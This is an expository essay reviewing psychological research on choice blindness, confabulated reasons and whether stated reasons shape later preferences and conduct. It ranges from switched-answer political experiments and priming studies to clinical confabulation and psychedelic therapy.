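Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that people's ratings would shift toward what they chose even if choosing changed nothing. Suppose a woman likes Lisbon slightly more than Oslo, but her ratings are a bit haphazard and she gives both cities 4 out of 6. She will probably choose Lisbon. When she rates the cities again, the random error in her ratings will probably be different, and Lisbon will probably come out ahead because she liked it more all along. A researcher who sorts the cities by her choice will then think that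 choosing Lisbon made her like it more.

To test this, Chen and Risen had some people rate everything twice before making any choice. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (2013), a review of the method, explains that this is a fair control because the later choice still reveals what people prefer but can't have affected ratings they have already given. Chen and Risen found that the ratings of the things people later chose rose anyway.

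Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) used a similar control in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?* They asked 39 students in London to rate how happy they would be to spend a holiday in each of 80 places. Nineteen of the students then made hypothetical choices between pairs of places, most of which they had rated equally, while a computer picked at random for the other twenty. Everyone rated the places again a few minutes later, and 18 of the students, nine from each group, did so once more between two and a half and three years after that. The nine for whom the computer had picked then chose between the same pairs themselves.

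The students gave higher ratings to places after choosing them from equally rated pairs, and those ratings were still higher about three years later. Ratings of places the computer had picked did not rise. When the researchers sorted the second group's ratings by the choices those students eventually made, they found a rise in the ratings from the first session, as Chen and Risen would expect, but it was smaller than the rise among students who had chosen for themselves at the time.

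This goes a long way towards meeting the criticism, though nine people per group is a very small sample for a claim about effects lasting years. The control group also made its choices some three years after the first ratings. The students' tastes may have changed by then, so the control may underestimate how much an immediate choice merely reveals existing preferences. Sharot and colleagues add that nobody in their study had gone on the holidays. They cite a 1971 follow-up of business school graduates suggesting that people stop overvaluing what they chose once they have experience of it. Similarly, a shopper who has praised a pair of stockings may stop liking them if they itch.

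Other researchers have avoided the problem by having people choose before they know what the options are. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan, 2010), participants thought they were choosing between holiday destinations that flashed up too briefly to see, but the screen showed only nonsense symbols. They still rated the places they had supposedly chosen more highly afterwards. In *When Flexibility Is Stable* (Coppin, Delplanque and colleagues, 2012), people chose whether to pay for each smell before smelling it, and the choice had an effect on their ratings that lasted a week. Johansson and colleagues think people may just have been justifying the expense.

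Switching people's choices also answers the criticism, because the experimenter decides which face someone will believe she chose, whatever she really preferred. Chen and Risen had themselves recommended manipulating people's choices. Johansson and colleagues regrouped their results by whether people believed they had picked the left or right face, and found that people tended to pick that face when they chose again, and to rate it higher. This is good evidence that a false belief about what one chose can change one's preferences, at least for the length of an experiment.

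### Switched political answers

Choice blindness also occurs with political attitudes, which people are supposed to hold more firmly than opinions about a stranger's face. Sivén and colleagues describe an experiment shortly before a Swedish general election in which people corrected only 22% of their switched answers to policy questions. Almost half of them also changed how they intended to vote in the direction of the switches. But the researchers didn't check later whether their attitudes had changed for good.

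*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments at Lund University in Sweden that tested whether changes of attitude last. The first had 140 participants and the second 232. Each participant marked on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve proposals, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how confident they were. The proposals included making the state responsible for schools instead of local councils, and offering free help with homework to all pupils. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with each participant. By then the tablet had moved two of the four marks to the other side of the scale, so someone who had put 80 for free homework help might see their mark at 25.

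All the participants read each proposal aloud and said, going by the mark, whether they agreed with it and how strongly. A randomly chosen half also had to explain why they held that view, while the experimenter listened without joining in. Anyone who thought a mark was wrong could move it. The participants rated the proposals again on paper a few minutes later, and a third time about a week later. The researchers told them about the switches only after the third rating.

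Participants corrected 48% of the switched answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. They hardly changed their views on the proposals where they had made a correction. Where they had accepted the switch, 73% of their answers in the first experiment and 67% in the second were on the new side of the scale a few minutes later. A week later, 41% and 47% still were. For unswitched answers, the share that changed sides never exceeded 17%.

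These percentages could mislead, because people who accept a switch may have been less sure of their views to begin with. It is fairer to compare all the switched answers, including those that participants corrected, with all the unswitched ones, because answers were switched at random. By this measure, the switches moved people's attitudes towards the false answer by 13 points in the first experiment and 12 in the second. A week later, the differences were about 5 and 7 points. The effect is modest, but it came from a single false mark on a screen, and participants had spent the week with their usual friends and news.

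Sivén and colleagues had already reported the first experiment in 2016, with the same 140 people and an average of 6.3 days between the sessions, so their paper is not separate evidence. The second experiment is a true replication, though the same research group ran it. Strandberg also describes in his thesis two experiments during the 2016 American presidential election, in which false feedback led people to express less polarised views of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Democrats and Republicans were equally susceptible.

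### Did arguing for the false answer make a difference?

People who argued for a switched answer changed their views more than people who only read it out. Across both experiments, those who accepted a switch and only read it out had moved about 20 points from their original view a few minutes later, and were still 10 points away after a week. Those who also argued for it had moved about 30 points, and were still 20 points away after a week.

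Again, this comparison leaves out everyone who corrected the switch. In both experiments, people who had to give reasons corrected about ten percentage points more of the switches than people who didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps some of them found they had nothing to say in favour of the answer. If so, the people who accepted a switch and argued for it may have been easier to persuade than those who accepted one without defending it. Across all the switched answers, including the corrected ones, people who had to give reasons moved only about 3 points further, which was not statistically significant in either experiment.

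This may not explain the whole difference, since people's initial confidence was only weakly related to how far their attitudes moved. But the experiments give much stronger evidence that people's attitudes change when they believe they gave an answer than that arguing for the answer changes their attitudes further.

In the second experiment, participants who accepted a switch moved no further towards the false answer if they had talked for longer, though arguing for longer might be expected to shift attitudes more if arguing does help to shift them. Those who corrected a switch, however, moved further towards the false answer the longer they had taken over it. Strandberg and colleagues think these participants had often begun to build a case for the false answer before they corrected the switch. The participants may also have taken longer because they were less sure.

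People were more likely to correct a switch if their original view was strong and they were confident about it. In the second experiment, participants also tested their analytical skill on three puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Those who solved more puzzles corrected more switches. Self-reported political involvement did not predict corrections, which contradicts some earlier findings by the same researchers. Neither analytical skill nor political involvement predicted how far people's attitudes moved.

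Strandberg and colleagues explain their results by self-perception, the idea that people work out their attitudes partly from what they believe they have said, much as they would work out someone else's. On this view, people who hear themselves argue for a proposal gain further evidence that they support it, even if they don't feel committed to anything. The researchers also suggest that giving reasons to an experimenter might work as a public commitment, but they didn't test this.

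Comparing their two groups would be a poor test of it in any case. Even the people who gave no reasons told the experimenter whether they agreed with each proposal, and on McGeer's or Frankish's account this already commits them. Both groups later rated the same proposals with the same wording, so some people may have remembered and repeated their last answer.

### Choice error or choice change

There are two ways to describe a participant who has accepted the wrong photograph and is praising the smile in it. On the "choice error" reading, she is wrong about which face she chose and credits herself with a preference she doesn't have. On the "choice change" reading, she has come to prefer the face in the wrong photograph and is right about her preference, but she hasn't noticed that it changed or that a trick changed it.

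On either reading, if she says "I chose her because she smiled", she is wrong about the past. The readings differ over whether she prefers the second face when she says this. Some people later picked the new face or kept the new political answer, which supports choice change in their case, since this would be strange if they still preferred the old one. But many people went back to their first face, and after a week more than half of the accepted political answers were no longer on the new side. These people may never have changed their minds, or they may have changed them and then changed back. The two readings may be too crude for the political answers, because on average people ended up somewhere between the answer they had given and the one on the screen.

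A participant could also be wrong when she starts to explain her choice and have changed her attitude by the time she finishes. This would be the clearest case of a made-up reason coming true, but to detect it a researcher would have to measure people's preferences both before and after they gave their reasons. The experiments with faces measured preferences only afterwards. In the political experiments, people who gave no reasons also changed their attitudes, so some of the change evidently doesn't depend on explaining.

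Choice change implies less of a failure of self-knowledge, but it gives the regulative view less support. If the participant already prefers the second face when she starts talking, what she says matches her preference, and she has no mismatch to correct. When she picks that face again, she is acting on that preference. If she was in error, picking the face later might be upward self-regulation, but it might also be habit or a vague memory of having liked that one.

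Participants who corrected the tablet regulated themselves in a different way, by making the record of what they had said match what they thought. Those who accepted the switch let the record change what they thought. McGeer's account doesn't emphasise this drawback of living up to one's word. A conscientious person who wants to be consistent can be misled by anyone who can alter the record of what she has said, and may then defend the altered answer with reasons of her own.

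### What the experiments leave untested

None of these experiments fully tests whether a stated reason governs later conduct, because they change which choice or answer people take to be their own, not their reason for it. Strandberg and colleagues also varied whether people argued for the answer, but participants came up with their own arguments, and the researchers measured only their later attitudes to the same proposals.

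Suppose two participants have both accepted that they support free homework help. One says it would let children from poorer families catch up, and the other says it would give tired parents a quieter evening. If they have come to hold those reasons, the first should become more supportive of extra teachers for schools in poor areas, and the second of longer opening hours for after-school clubs. But both could go on supporting homework help for a week without thinking about their reasons again. Strandberg and colleagues recommend studying the content of people's arguments, but people may pick arguments that fit views they already had. It would be better to randomly assign participants to be led to one reason or the other, and then ask them all about the teachers and the clubs.

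The experiments also can't show whether people would hold themselves to their new answers if someone challenged them. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, repeated the experiment with faces in Singapore and found that the switches no longer affected people's ratings two weeks later. Sivén and colleagues suggest this may be because participants had learned about the trick before they judged the faces again. If so, they didn't keep their new preferences once they knew where those preferences came from. Josephine, by contrast, went on buying her favourite knit after someone told her what had really caused her first choice. The Swedish participants heard about the switches only after they had given their last answers, so nobody knows how many would have kept their new attitudes after being told.

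## Experiments on whether people act on the reasons they give

Researchers can test whether people act on reasons they have made up by getting them to do something without knowing why, letting them explain it, and watching what they do next. Psychologists have often tried to do the first step by priming, or exposing people to words, pictures or stories that influence their behaviour without their realising it. In one experiment, people who had solved a word-search puzzle containing words like "helpful" and "support" cooperated more in a later fishing game, but didn't think the puzzle had influenced them.

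Gabriele Oettingen and colleagues suggested in 2006 that people can fall into an "explanatory vacuum" when they act on a goal they are unaware of. The researchers primed some people to compete in a task that called for cooperation and openly told others to compete. The primed group felt worse afterwards. Both groups had broken a norm, but only the people told to compete could say why. On this view, people invent reasons partly to relieve the discomfort.

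### Chocolates and cookies

In *Explaining unexplainable food choices*, Adriaanse, Kroese and colleagues (2018) report two experiments on this idea. In the first, 125 female students did a word-recognition task and then tasted chocolates. For some students, the task included words about enjoying food, shown for 23 milliseconds. These students ate about 34 grams of chocolate on average, and the others ate about 24 grams. All the students then read an article claiming that concentrating makes people crave sugar, and rated how much concentration the word task had required.

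Among the students primed with food words, those who tried harder to restrict their snacking rated the task as more demanding (β = 0.36, so a student one standard deviation stricter gave a rating about a third of a standard deviation higher). The researchers found no such link among unprimed students, or among primed students whom they had told that the words might have made them eat more. This suggests that the strict dieters were looking for an excuse, and stopped needing one when they learned the real explanation. But each group had only about forty students, and the researchers found no sign of the discomfort that was supposed to make the dieters look for an excuse. They also did not ask the students why they had eaten so much, so the ratings are only indirect evidence of a reason.

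In the second experiment, the researchers did ask students about their reasons. They flashed happy or angry faces before blue and green squares, then offered 96 students a cookie in a blue or a green wrapper. The students chose the colour that had followed happy faces 62% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. After the students had chosen, descriptions appeared that presented one cookie as low in sugar and the other as creamy and sweet. A fake computer error made it hard to remember when the descriptions had appeared. Students who learned that they had picked the low-sugar cookie rated health as a more important reason for their choice than the others did, at 2.8 against 1.7 on a seven-point scale, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. There was no such difference for taste.

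Adriaanse and colleagues argue that health can't have influenced a choice the students had already made. But after the fake error, the students had to choose again while looking at the descriptions, and the researchers excluded the 14 who switched. Someone who disliked low-sugar cookies could switch and drop out of the results, and someone who stayed may have done so partly because the cookie was healthy. Even the students with the low-sugar cookie rated health fairly low.

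The researchers didn't look at what anyone ate later, leaving that to future research. But a dieter might, for example, eat too much chocolate because of a prime and blame a bad day. She would then have this excuse ready the next time, and might eventually see herself as an emotional eater and start to behave like one.

Other work supports the first part of this account. In *'I ate too much so I must have been sad'*, Adriaanse, Prinsen and colleagues (2016) tested whether people blame overeating on their mood by telling some participants, falsely, that they had eaten too much. Those who already thought of themselves as emotional eaters then remembered having felt worse before eating, although they hadn't reported feeling worse at the time. The samples were small, with 46 and 60 students according to a conference abstract by de Ridder, de Witt Huberts and colleagues that appears to describe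 the same work.

The evidence is less favourable to the second part. In laboratories and in daily life, researchers have repeatedly failed to find that self-described emotional eaters eat more when they are upset, as they should if "I eat because I'm sad" governed their eating. This isn't a problem for Frankish's account, since hardly anyone undertakes to eat when sad, but on Velleman's account the self-description should give people some inclination to do so. These studies can't settle the matter, because they compare people who already describe themselves differently instead of assigning the descriptions at random.

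### The trivia games

The closest experiment to the one needed is in Bar-Anan, Wilson and Hassin (2010), *Inaccurate self-knowledge formation as a result of automatic behavior*. They first showed that people can be wrong about which feature of an option led them to choose it. Men read a story that ended either with a hint of romance or in another way, then chose between online tutors called Jessica and Jason. Those who had read the romantic ending leaned more towards Jessica. They also reported more interest in the topic she taught, whichever topic the researchers had assigned her. Almost all the men in both groups said that the topic was the only reason for their choice.

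In their last study, 127 students read about somebody who planned either to earn money or to return a CD. They then used pictures to choose between two trivia games, and one of the pictures included banknotes. After they chose, the researchers told them that one game was "pretty challenging" and the other "fairly easy", but had assigned these labels at random. Everyone then answered the same mixture of hard and easy questions and rated how much they liked challenges. Finally, they chose to read tips on either making money or pursuing challenges.

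Among students who had read about earning money, 59% chose the tips on challenges if their game was the challenging one, compared with 24% if it was the easy one. The odds of choosing those tips were about 4.6 times higher for students with the challenging game. Among students who had read about the CD, the figures were nearly the same (47% and 46%). So students seem to have formed a false idea of why they chose a game and then acted on it in a different kind of choice, even though the other tips matched what the researchers had primed them to want.

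If this result is sound, it largely meets the first condition for a reason that governs conduct. The difficulty of the games can't have caused the students' first choice, and their next choice was of a new kind. However, the researchers varied which reason was available, not which reason the students gave, and they asked for reasons only after the students had chosen their tips. By then the students had rated their liking for challenges, which is a self-ascription, and some may have felt bound by it. Others may have inferred that they liked challenges, as Strandberg and colleagues supposed of their Swedish participants. The study took place in one session, so it can't show whether the effect would have lasted until the following week.

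There are also reasons to doubt the result. The difference between the two groups of students was only just statistically significant. For the comparison between 59% and 24%, the article gives a p-value of .005, but its test statistic (χ² = 5.05) implies about .025. The gap also seems too large for the explanation. Of the students who read about earning money, 60% chose the game with banknotes, compared with 45% of the others, a difference that was not quite significant. So the story changed the choice of roughly 15 students in every 100. The rest would have chosen the same game anyway, presumably for the same kinds of reasons as the other students, who didn't go on to favour the matching tips. On this explanation, the story could produce a gap of at most 15 percentage points, not 35. Bar-Anan and colleagues could say that the story also played some part in choices it didn't change, but I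 think it more likely that chance inflated the gap.

### How far priming has held up

All these experiments depend on priming, and since they began, other researchers have failed to reproduce several of the best-known priming results. In 2014, for example, Richard Klein and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a faint picture of banknotes was supposed to make people more favourable to the existing social system. They tested more than 6,000 people and found no effect. A 2015 meta-analysis of priming and behaviour by Weingarten and colleagues found a modest average effect of 0.35 standard deviations, but such averages can be too high if researchers tend not to publish failures.

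As of 2017, no other team had reported an effect like the one with the trivia games. Adriaanse and colleagues borrowed the method of revealing information after the choice, but they reproduced only the first half of the result, in which people explain a choice by something they learned after making it. Still, the design could work without priming, which serves only to hide the real cause of a choice. A row of identical stockings or a card trick could also hide it.

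### When explaining a preference makes it a worse guide

Timothy Wilson, who ran the stocking experiment with Nisbett, later studied what happens when people analyse their reasons. In 1984, he and his colleagues asked some students to think about why they felt as they did about something before rating it, and asked others only to rate it. In one experiment, the students rated puzzles and then could play with them. In another, they rated their own romantic relationships, and the researchers later checked which couples were still together. The ratings predicted what happened next less well when students had analysed their reasons first.

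Wilson's explanation is that people think of reasons that sound plausible and are easy to put into words. These may have little to do with what produces the feeling, but people adjust their stated attitude to fit them. Later the old feeling returns and guides what they do. (This agrees with the general view of Wilson and Dunn (2004), in *Self-Knowledge*, that people's motives and the architecture of their minds both make it difficult to know themselves.)

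In a 1993 experiment, Wilson and colleagues let students choose a poster to take home. Those who first analysed why they liked or disliked each poster were more likely than the others to choose a humorous one over a print of a famous painting, perhaps because it is easier to explain what is good about a humorous poster. A few weeks later, they were less satisfied with their choice than the students who had not analysed their reasons.

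These results are hard to reconcile with the view that stating reasons brings conduct into line with words. If that view were right, people who state their reasons should act as they say more often than people who don't. Wilson found that people changed what they said but did not change their conduct to match.

McGeer could reply that the students who analysed their relationships had reached a conclusion but had done none of the work of turning it into a belief, and that no friend was there to remind them of it. The results look worse for Moran, who thinks that turning a conclusion into a belief normally takes no further work. But he could reply that the students weren't deliberating, because they were asking what caused their feelings about their partners, not whether their partners were worth loving.

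The poster experiment also gives the defender some support, because the students' reasons seem to have guided the choice they made a few minutes later. Their liking for the poster they chose did not last, but they never had to choose a second one, so the experiment does not show whether they still went by the same reasons.

But Wilson and colleagues also found that analysing reasons had little effect on people who knew a lot about the subject. If so, giving reasons shifts attitudes most in people who have thought least about the matter, like the shopper who had never considered the knit. In Wilson's account, the shift also tends to wear off. A confabulated reason would then need reinforcement, such as repetition or other people's expectations, to keep guiding someone.

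### Being told what one is like

Teachers and parents supply both repetition and expectations. *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (1975), by Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diane Bolen, reports the experiment that Velleman discusses. It directly tested whether ascribing a trait to someone can shape that person. The children were ten or eleven years old. One group was called tidy, another was told to be tidy, and a third received no treatment. Calling children tidy worked better than telling them to be tidy.

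A second study applied the method to seven- and eight-year-olds' arithmetic. Children whom adults repeatedly described as good at maths, or as trying hard at it, improved more than children whom adults urged to do well. Macmillan's textbook chart of both studies, *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, shows that the researchers took their final measurements several weeks after the first ones. The interval in the trivia experiment was only a few minutes.

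The result partly supports Zawidzki and McGeer, since a description did change the children's behaviour. But if descriptions work by reminding people of a norm, telling the children that they should be tidy ought to have worked too. Miller and colleagues suggested that it didn't work because "you should be tidy" implies that the child isn't. That seems plausible, and it would mean that children respond less to the norm than to what adults seem to think of them. But children whom the researchers simply rewarded for solving maths problems also did well, so part of the benefit may have come from the praise in the description.

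Nobody in these studies asked the children to describe themselves. Russell Fazio and colleagues came closer in 1981. An interviewer asked some students questions that invited sociable answers, such as how they would liven up a party, and asked others what makes it hard for them to open up to people. The students later described themselves as more or less outgoing, depending on the questions, and behaved accordingly towards a stranger. Since some of them became more reserved, flattery can't easily explain this result. But their answers were probably true, if incomplete, because nearly everyone has sometimes been lively and sometimes shy. The questions may also have brought one kind of memory to mind, and a person who has been thinking about parties might chat to a stranger without feeling that she has to live up to her answers.

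### Dissonance and the wish to be consistent

Psychologists usually explain such effects by a wish for consistency, and the best-known example is Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance. It holds that people feel uncomfortable when their attitudes and actions conflict, and often change the attitude to relieve the discomfort. Researchers typically test it by having people write an essay against their own view. They remind some of the writers that they are free to refuse, and tell the rest to write it. The first group should feel more discomfort, since they can't blame the experimenter, so their attitudes should move further towards what they wrote.

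The experiments behind cognitive dissonance theory were often very small. In a 1983 study by Croyle and Cooper, 30 students, ten in each group, wrote about banning alcohol on campus. The reported effect was 2.4 standard deviations, several times larger than is usual in social psychology. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment based on that study, with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. The experiment found no significant difference in attitudes between people who had been free to refuse the writing task and people who hadn't. However, those who wrote against their own view had different attitudes from those who wrote on a neutral subject.

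The essay made a difference, but feeling free to refuse it apparently did not. This counts against the idea that people changed their minds because they felt responsible for what they had written. It also weakens Velleman's reading of Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with the $1 and $20 payments. Perhaps people in the newer experiment found some of their own arguments convincing. Stated reasons could then influence people without any wish for consistency, though arguing for a switched answer added little in Strandberg's experiments.

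The result is less direct evidence against McGeer and Frankish. They are concerned with people who sincerely say what they think, and someone who writes an assigned essay hasn't committed herself to believing it. A theory of commitment could survive even if people feel no discomfort when they contradict themselves, as long as they recognise the contradiction and do something about it.

Psychologists are still arguing about the replication. *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* objects that its organisers mention no trial run, which might have revealed problems with the procedure. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, replies to other critics that much of the research on dissonance has the same faults as the early experiments, including samples too small to detect the effects in question. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* turns to evidence from outside the laboratory, about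 military conscripts, students whose fraternities humiliated them before admitting them, and groups whose prophecies failed. This evidence concerns how people come to terms with what they have been through, and does not by itself show that they act on the reasons they give for it.

### Applying the test

The table applies the first condition for a governing reason, that changing the reason changes later choices to match, to each design.

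| Design | Was the reason varied? | Was the later situation new? | Was the effect specific to the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookies (Adriaanse and colleagues) | Indirectly, through what people learned after choosing | No later behaviour measured | For health but not taste, and only in ratings of reasons |
| Trivia games (Bar-Anan and colleagues) | Indirectly, through what people learned after choosing | Yes, but in the same session | Yes, though only among primed students |
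| Analysing reasons (Wilson and colleagues) | No, people supplied their own | No, it concerned the same puzzles or partner | Not tested |
| Calling children tidy (Miller and colleagues) | No, adults ascribed a trait | No, but it came weeks later | Not tested |
| Leading questions (Fazio and colleagues) | No, self-descriptions varied | Yes, with a stranger | Yes, it matched the self-description |
| Essays (Vaidis and colleagues) | No, freedom to refuse varied | No, the topic was the same | Not tested |

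None of the researchers tested the second condition, that someone notices departures from the reason and corrects them. Bar-Anan and colleagues could have told some students that people who like a challenge don't usually pick the tips about money, then seen whether they changed their choice or decided that they had never liked challenges much. In the classroom, the adults who kept calling the children tidy could notice a dropped wrapper, but the comparison between groups doesn't show what happened when they did. If McGeer is right that other people do much of the correcting, a stated reason should have the least effect when nobody else hears it. A researcher could test this by having half the participants explain a choice to a friend they see every day, and the other half write the same explanation down and throw it away.

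## Clinical cases in which self-description fails to guide, or succeeds

Some people with brain damage keep describing themselves wrongly no matter how often relatives and doctors correct them. De Bruin and Strijbos say these patients gave them the idea that confabulation has a forward-looking side. The patients seem to have lost whatever other people use to make a doubtful self-description come true.

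### Patients who invent their past

People with Korsakoff's syndrome have severe amnesia and often give false accounts of what they have been doing. Strijbos and de Bruin think that these patients can't live up to what they say about themselves partly because they have almost no insight into their illness. Someone who knows that her memory is poor can keep a journal or ask her husband to remind her of appointments. These patients do neither, because they don't think anything is wrong.

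But some patients do act on what they say. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who went into hospital after a blood vessel burst in her brain. She was convinced she worked there, and repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see her patients. A young lawyer with brain inflammation searched desperately for her files because she thought she was due in court. According to Schnider, this is the disorder Korsakoff originally described. The patients act on false ideas, which mostly come from old habits, and justify their actions with made-up stories.

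Clinical confabulators can act as they say they will. The psychiatrist says she has patients to see, and she sets off to see them. But it is doubtful that her stated reason governs what she does. Her old working habits probably produce both the story and the walk, and she might set off even if nobody asked where she was going. She also fails the condition about correction, because she keeps looking for patients although she never finds any.

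### Mrs M

In 1995, the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran described a 76-year-old woman, Mrs M, whose left side was completely paralysed after a stroke. She was lucid on most subjects and correctly told him that it was late on a Tuesday afternoon, but she also told him that she could use both hands and that they were equally strong. She pointed at a student with her right hand when he asked her to, but when he asked her to point with her left, she neither moved nor spoke. He asked why she wasn't pointing, and she said that she hadn't wanted to.

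Mrs M was paralysed on one side of her body (hemiplegia) and had anosognosia, meaning she was unaware of her own disorder. Patients like her may say they can walk or climb stairs. Some also claim to have moved when they haven't, according to *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, a historical review from 2025.

Mrs M's last answer is a clear case of confabulation. It also removes the conflict between what she said about her hand and what the hand did, because a person with two good hands might well not feel like pointing. McGeer counts explanations and excuses among the proper responses to such a conflict, so Mrs M is at least responding in the right kind of way. But she could easily have checked her answer by deciding to point, and she showed no interest in doing so.

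### Self-know-how

De Bruin and Strijbos think clinical confabulation differs from the everyday kind because patients seem not to care when their words and conduct don't match. Ordinary people can usually repair such a mismatch, if necessary with a friend's help, whereas clinical patients don't respond to other people's attempts to help.

They call the missing skill "self-know-how". It concerns how someone treats herself when she explains herself to others, rather than what she says. Suppose a man tells a passenger that he is a patient driver and then shouts at a cyclist. With self-know-how, he might laugh and admit that he is only patient on empty roads, or he might wonder why cyclists annoy him. Without it, he would insist that he hadn't shouted, or wouldn't see why the passenger had mentioned it.

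Self-know-how takes curiosity, a readiness to admit mistakes, flexibility, some confidence and the ability to criticise oneself without contempt. It doesn't require perfect consistency, and De Bruin and Strijbos note that people can also fail by caring about consistency too much. Their examples include someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder who is tormented by doubts about what he has said, and a narcissist who can't bear to feel inferior when others hold him to account.

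On this view, Mrs M loses authority more because she can't deal with the evidence that she is wrong about her arm than because she is wrong. People can still take her word on subjects unrelated to her paralysis.

### Self-regulation, memory or awareness

A simpler explanation of these cases is that the patients lack information they need to regulate themselves, though their capacity to do so may be intact. A patient who has forgotten what she said this morning can't live up to it this afternoon, and a patient who believes that her arm works sees no mismatch to correct.

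Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because many people with amnesia don't confabulate in this way. Schnider's group showed both kinds of patient a long series of pictures and asked them to say when a picture came up again. They then repeated the test with the same pictures, so every picture looked familiar and people had to judge whether they had already seen it in the current round. Healthy people and non-confabulating amnesics did about as well as before, but the confabulators increasingly claimed to have seen pictures that hadn't yet appeared in that round. As individual patients recovered on this task, they also stopped confabulating.

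Schnider proposes that the brain normally marks a memory as irrelevant to the present before the person becomes conscious of it. In these patients, damage to the back of the orbitofrontal cortex (above the eyes) or to areas connected with it has disrupted this process. An old memory of having patients to see then feels like a current duty.

His group also asked amnesics to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. The confabulators learned this as well as the others, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the target stopped appearing where they expected it. This resembles the psychiatrist's failure to learn from her empty waiting room and comes close to what de Bruin and Strijbos describe, but nobody in the experiment was describing themselves. These patients seem to have a general difficulty giving up expectations that no longer hold, and their trouble with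 self-descriptions seems to follow from it.

Clinical confabulators keep some checks on their answers. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* reports that they don't make up an answer when researchers ask them something nobody could be expected to remember, such as what they did on 13 March 1985. Some also respond to correction. Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, treated patients in Granada who acted on their confabulations, for example by trying to leave for work. In nine sessions over three weeks, the patients learned short lists of items, tried to recall them, and heard which of their answers were right and which were wrong. Ten patients had the treatment immediately. They confabulated less afterwards, and their relatives noticed an improvement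 in daily life. Ten others on a waiting list did not improve while they waited, but the five who stayed for treatment improved after it.

The trial was small and not randomized. It also excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, so the treatment may not help patients with the classic form of Korsakoff's syndrome. Still, it casts doubt on de Bruin and Strijbos's suggestion that clinical confabulation differs from the everyday kind because other people's efforts to help have no effect. Perhaps the help has to be of the right sort. Triviño and colleagues think that unsystematic correction, which is presumably what most patients get from their families, may even strengthen confabulations. Triviño and colleagues also avoided diaries, partly because patients who don't know they are ill see no point in them.

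Mrs M's difficulty was evidently not amnesia. She may simply have been unaware of her paralysis, but awareness can be partial. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, another review from 2025, mentions patients who deny that they are paralysed yet avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. Unlike the parent who praises family life but works late, these patients act sensibly and describe themselves wrongly. To correct the description, they would only have to report what they already do. Their failure to do so gives some support to de Bruin and Strijbos, since information about the paralysis seems to guide the patients' movements but not what they say. But a patient who doesn't notice that she is avoiding such tasks has nothing to report, so simple unawareness also fits.

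The pattern of lost awareness supports the simpler explanation more clearly. Many patients with damage to the right side of the brain also ignore things on their left, which neurologists call neglect. In *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (2000), Jehkonen and colleagues assessed 57 patients with right-sided strokes. Ten knew about their weakness on one side but not their neglect, and two knew about their neglect but not their weakness. A patient who had lost a general skill of dealing with evidence against herself should have trouble recognising both. De Bruin and Strijbos can say that the skill may fail on one subject only, but then it is hard to tell a missing skill from a missing piece of information.

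A preliminary result from one patient points the other way. In *Mind Over Body*, a Scientific American article, Horgan mentions a woman who would acknowledge her paralysis when Ramachandran falsely told her he had given her a paralysing anaesthetic. She could apparently accept that her arm didn't move if she had a harmless reason. That suggests wanting to make sense of herself, or to save face, influenced what she would admit.

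I think de Bruin and Strijbos describe well why other people stop taking these patients' word, but they haven't identified a single capacity that the patients lack. To live up to a self-description, a person has to remember it, tell past from present, perceive her own condition and learn from disappointment, and brain damage can take away any of these. Case reports are good evidence for a list like this because they show what happens when one capacity is missing. They can't show how often healthy people's made-up reasons guide them, since a shopper who makes up a reason for choosing a pair of stockings may have all these capacities and never use them to live up to that reason.

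### An insight that becomes true later

Psychotherapy offers more hopeful cases. In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), the philosopher Chris Letheby defends therapy with drugs such as psilocybin against the objection that it works by giving people comforting delusions. He argues that patients get better because they change their beliefs about themselves, not because they come to believe in a divine consciousness. In his view, the drugs loosen people's fixed ideas about themselves, which lets them notice things they had overlooked.

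Caporuscio (2022), in *Belief Now, True Belief Later*, objects that loosening people's fixed ideas could lead them to false beliefs about themselves as easily as true ones. She develops Letheby's example of Maria, who comes away from a psychedelic session with three new beliefs: that she has a deep desire for human connection, that a relative she considered greedy is really anxious, and that all moments in time are equally real. Caporuscio supposes the first belief is false. For most of her adult life, Maria has kept her distance from people and rarely wished for anything else.

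During the session, Maria stops thinking of herself as self-sufficient and opens up to the people looking after her. Over the following months, she keeps opening up to her family and friends, and eventually she does enjoy and want their company. Her belief about herself has come true because she acted on it. Her belief about the relative could come true only if he changed in response to her new warmth, and her belief about time can't be made true.

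Caporuscio sets conditions on this. The drug wears off in hours, but Maria has to change her habits over months, while sober. A therapist should help her decide which of her new beliefs are worth committing to and plan how to live by them. If she doesn't change how she lives, the belief will probably stay false and she will probably drop it.

The same process can do harm. A depressed man who believes he can't enjoy going out will stay at home and have no chance to enjoy it. Someone who has a bad trip may conclude she is incapable of happiness and start to live accordingly. Caporuscio therefore recommends careful preparation, moderate doses, a controlled setting and support afterwards, so that patients can keep good ideas and recognise and discard damaging ones.

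Her argument explains why the months after a session matter, but Maria is an imaginary patient. Caporuscio cites evidence that psychological support predicts better results, and Letheby would expect this too, because he thinks therapists help patients check their insights. The drug, or the kindness of the people in the room, might also have made Maria more sociable even without her belief. To separate these effects, researchers would have to give patients the same drug and care but vary what they are led to conclude about themselves.

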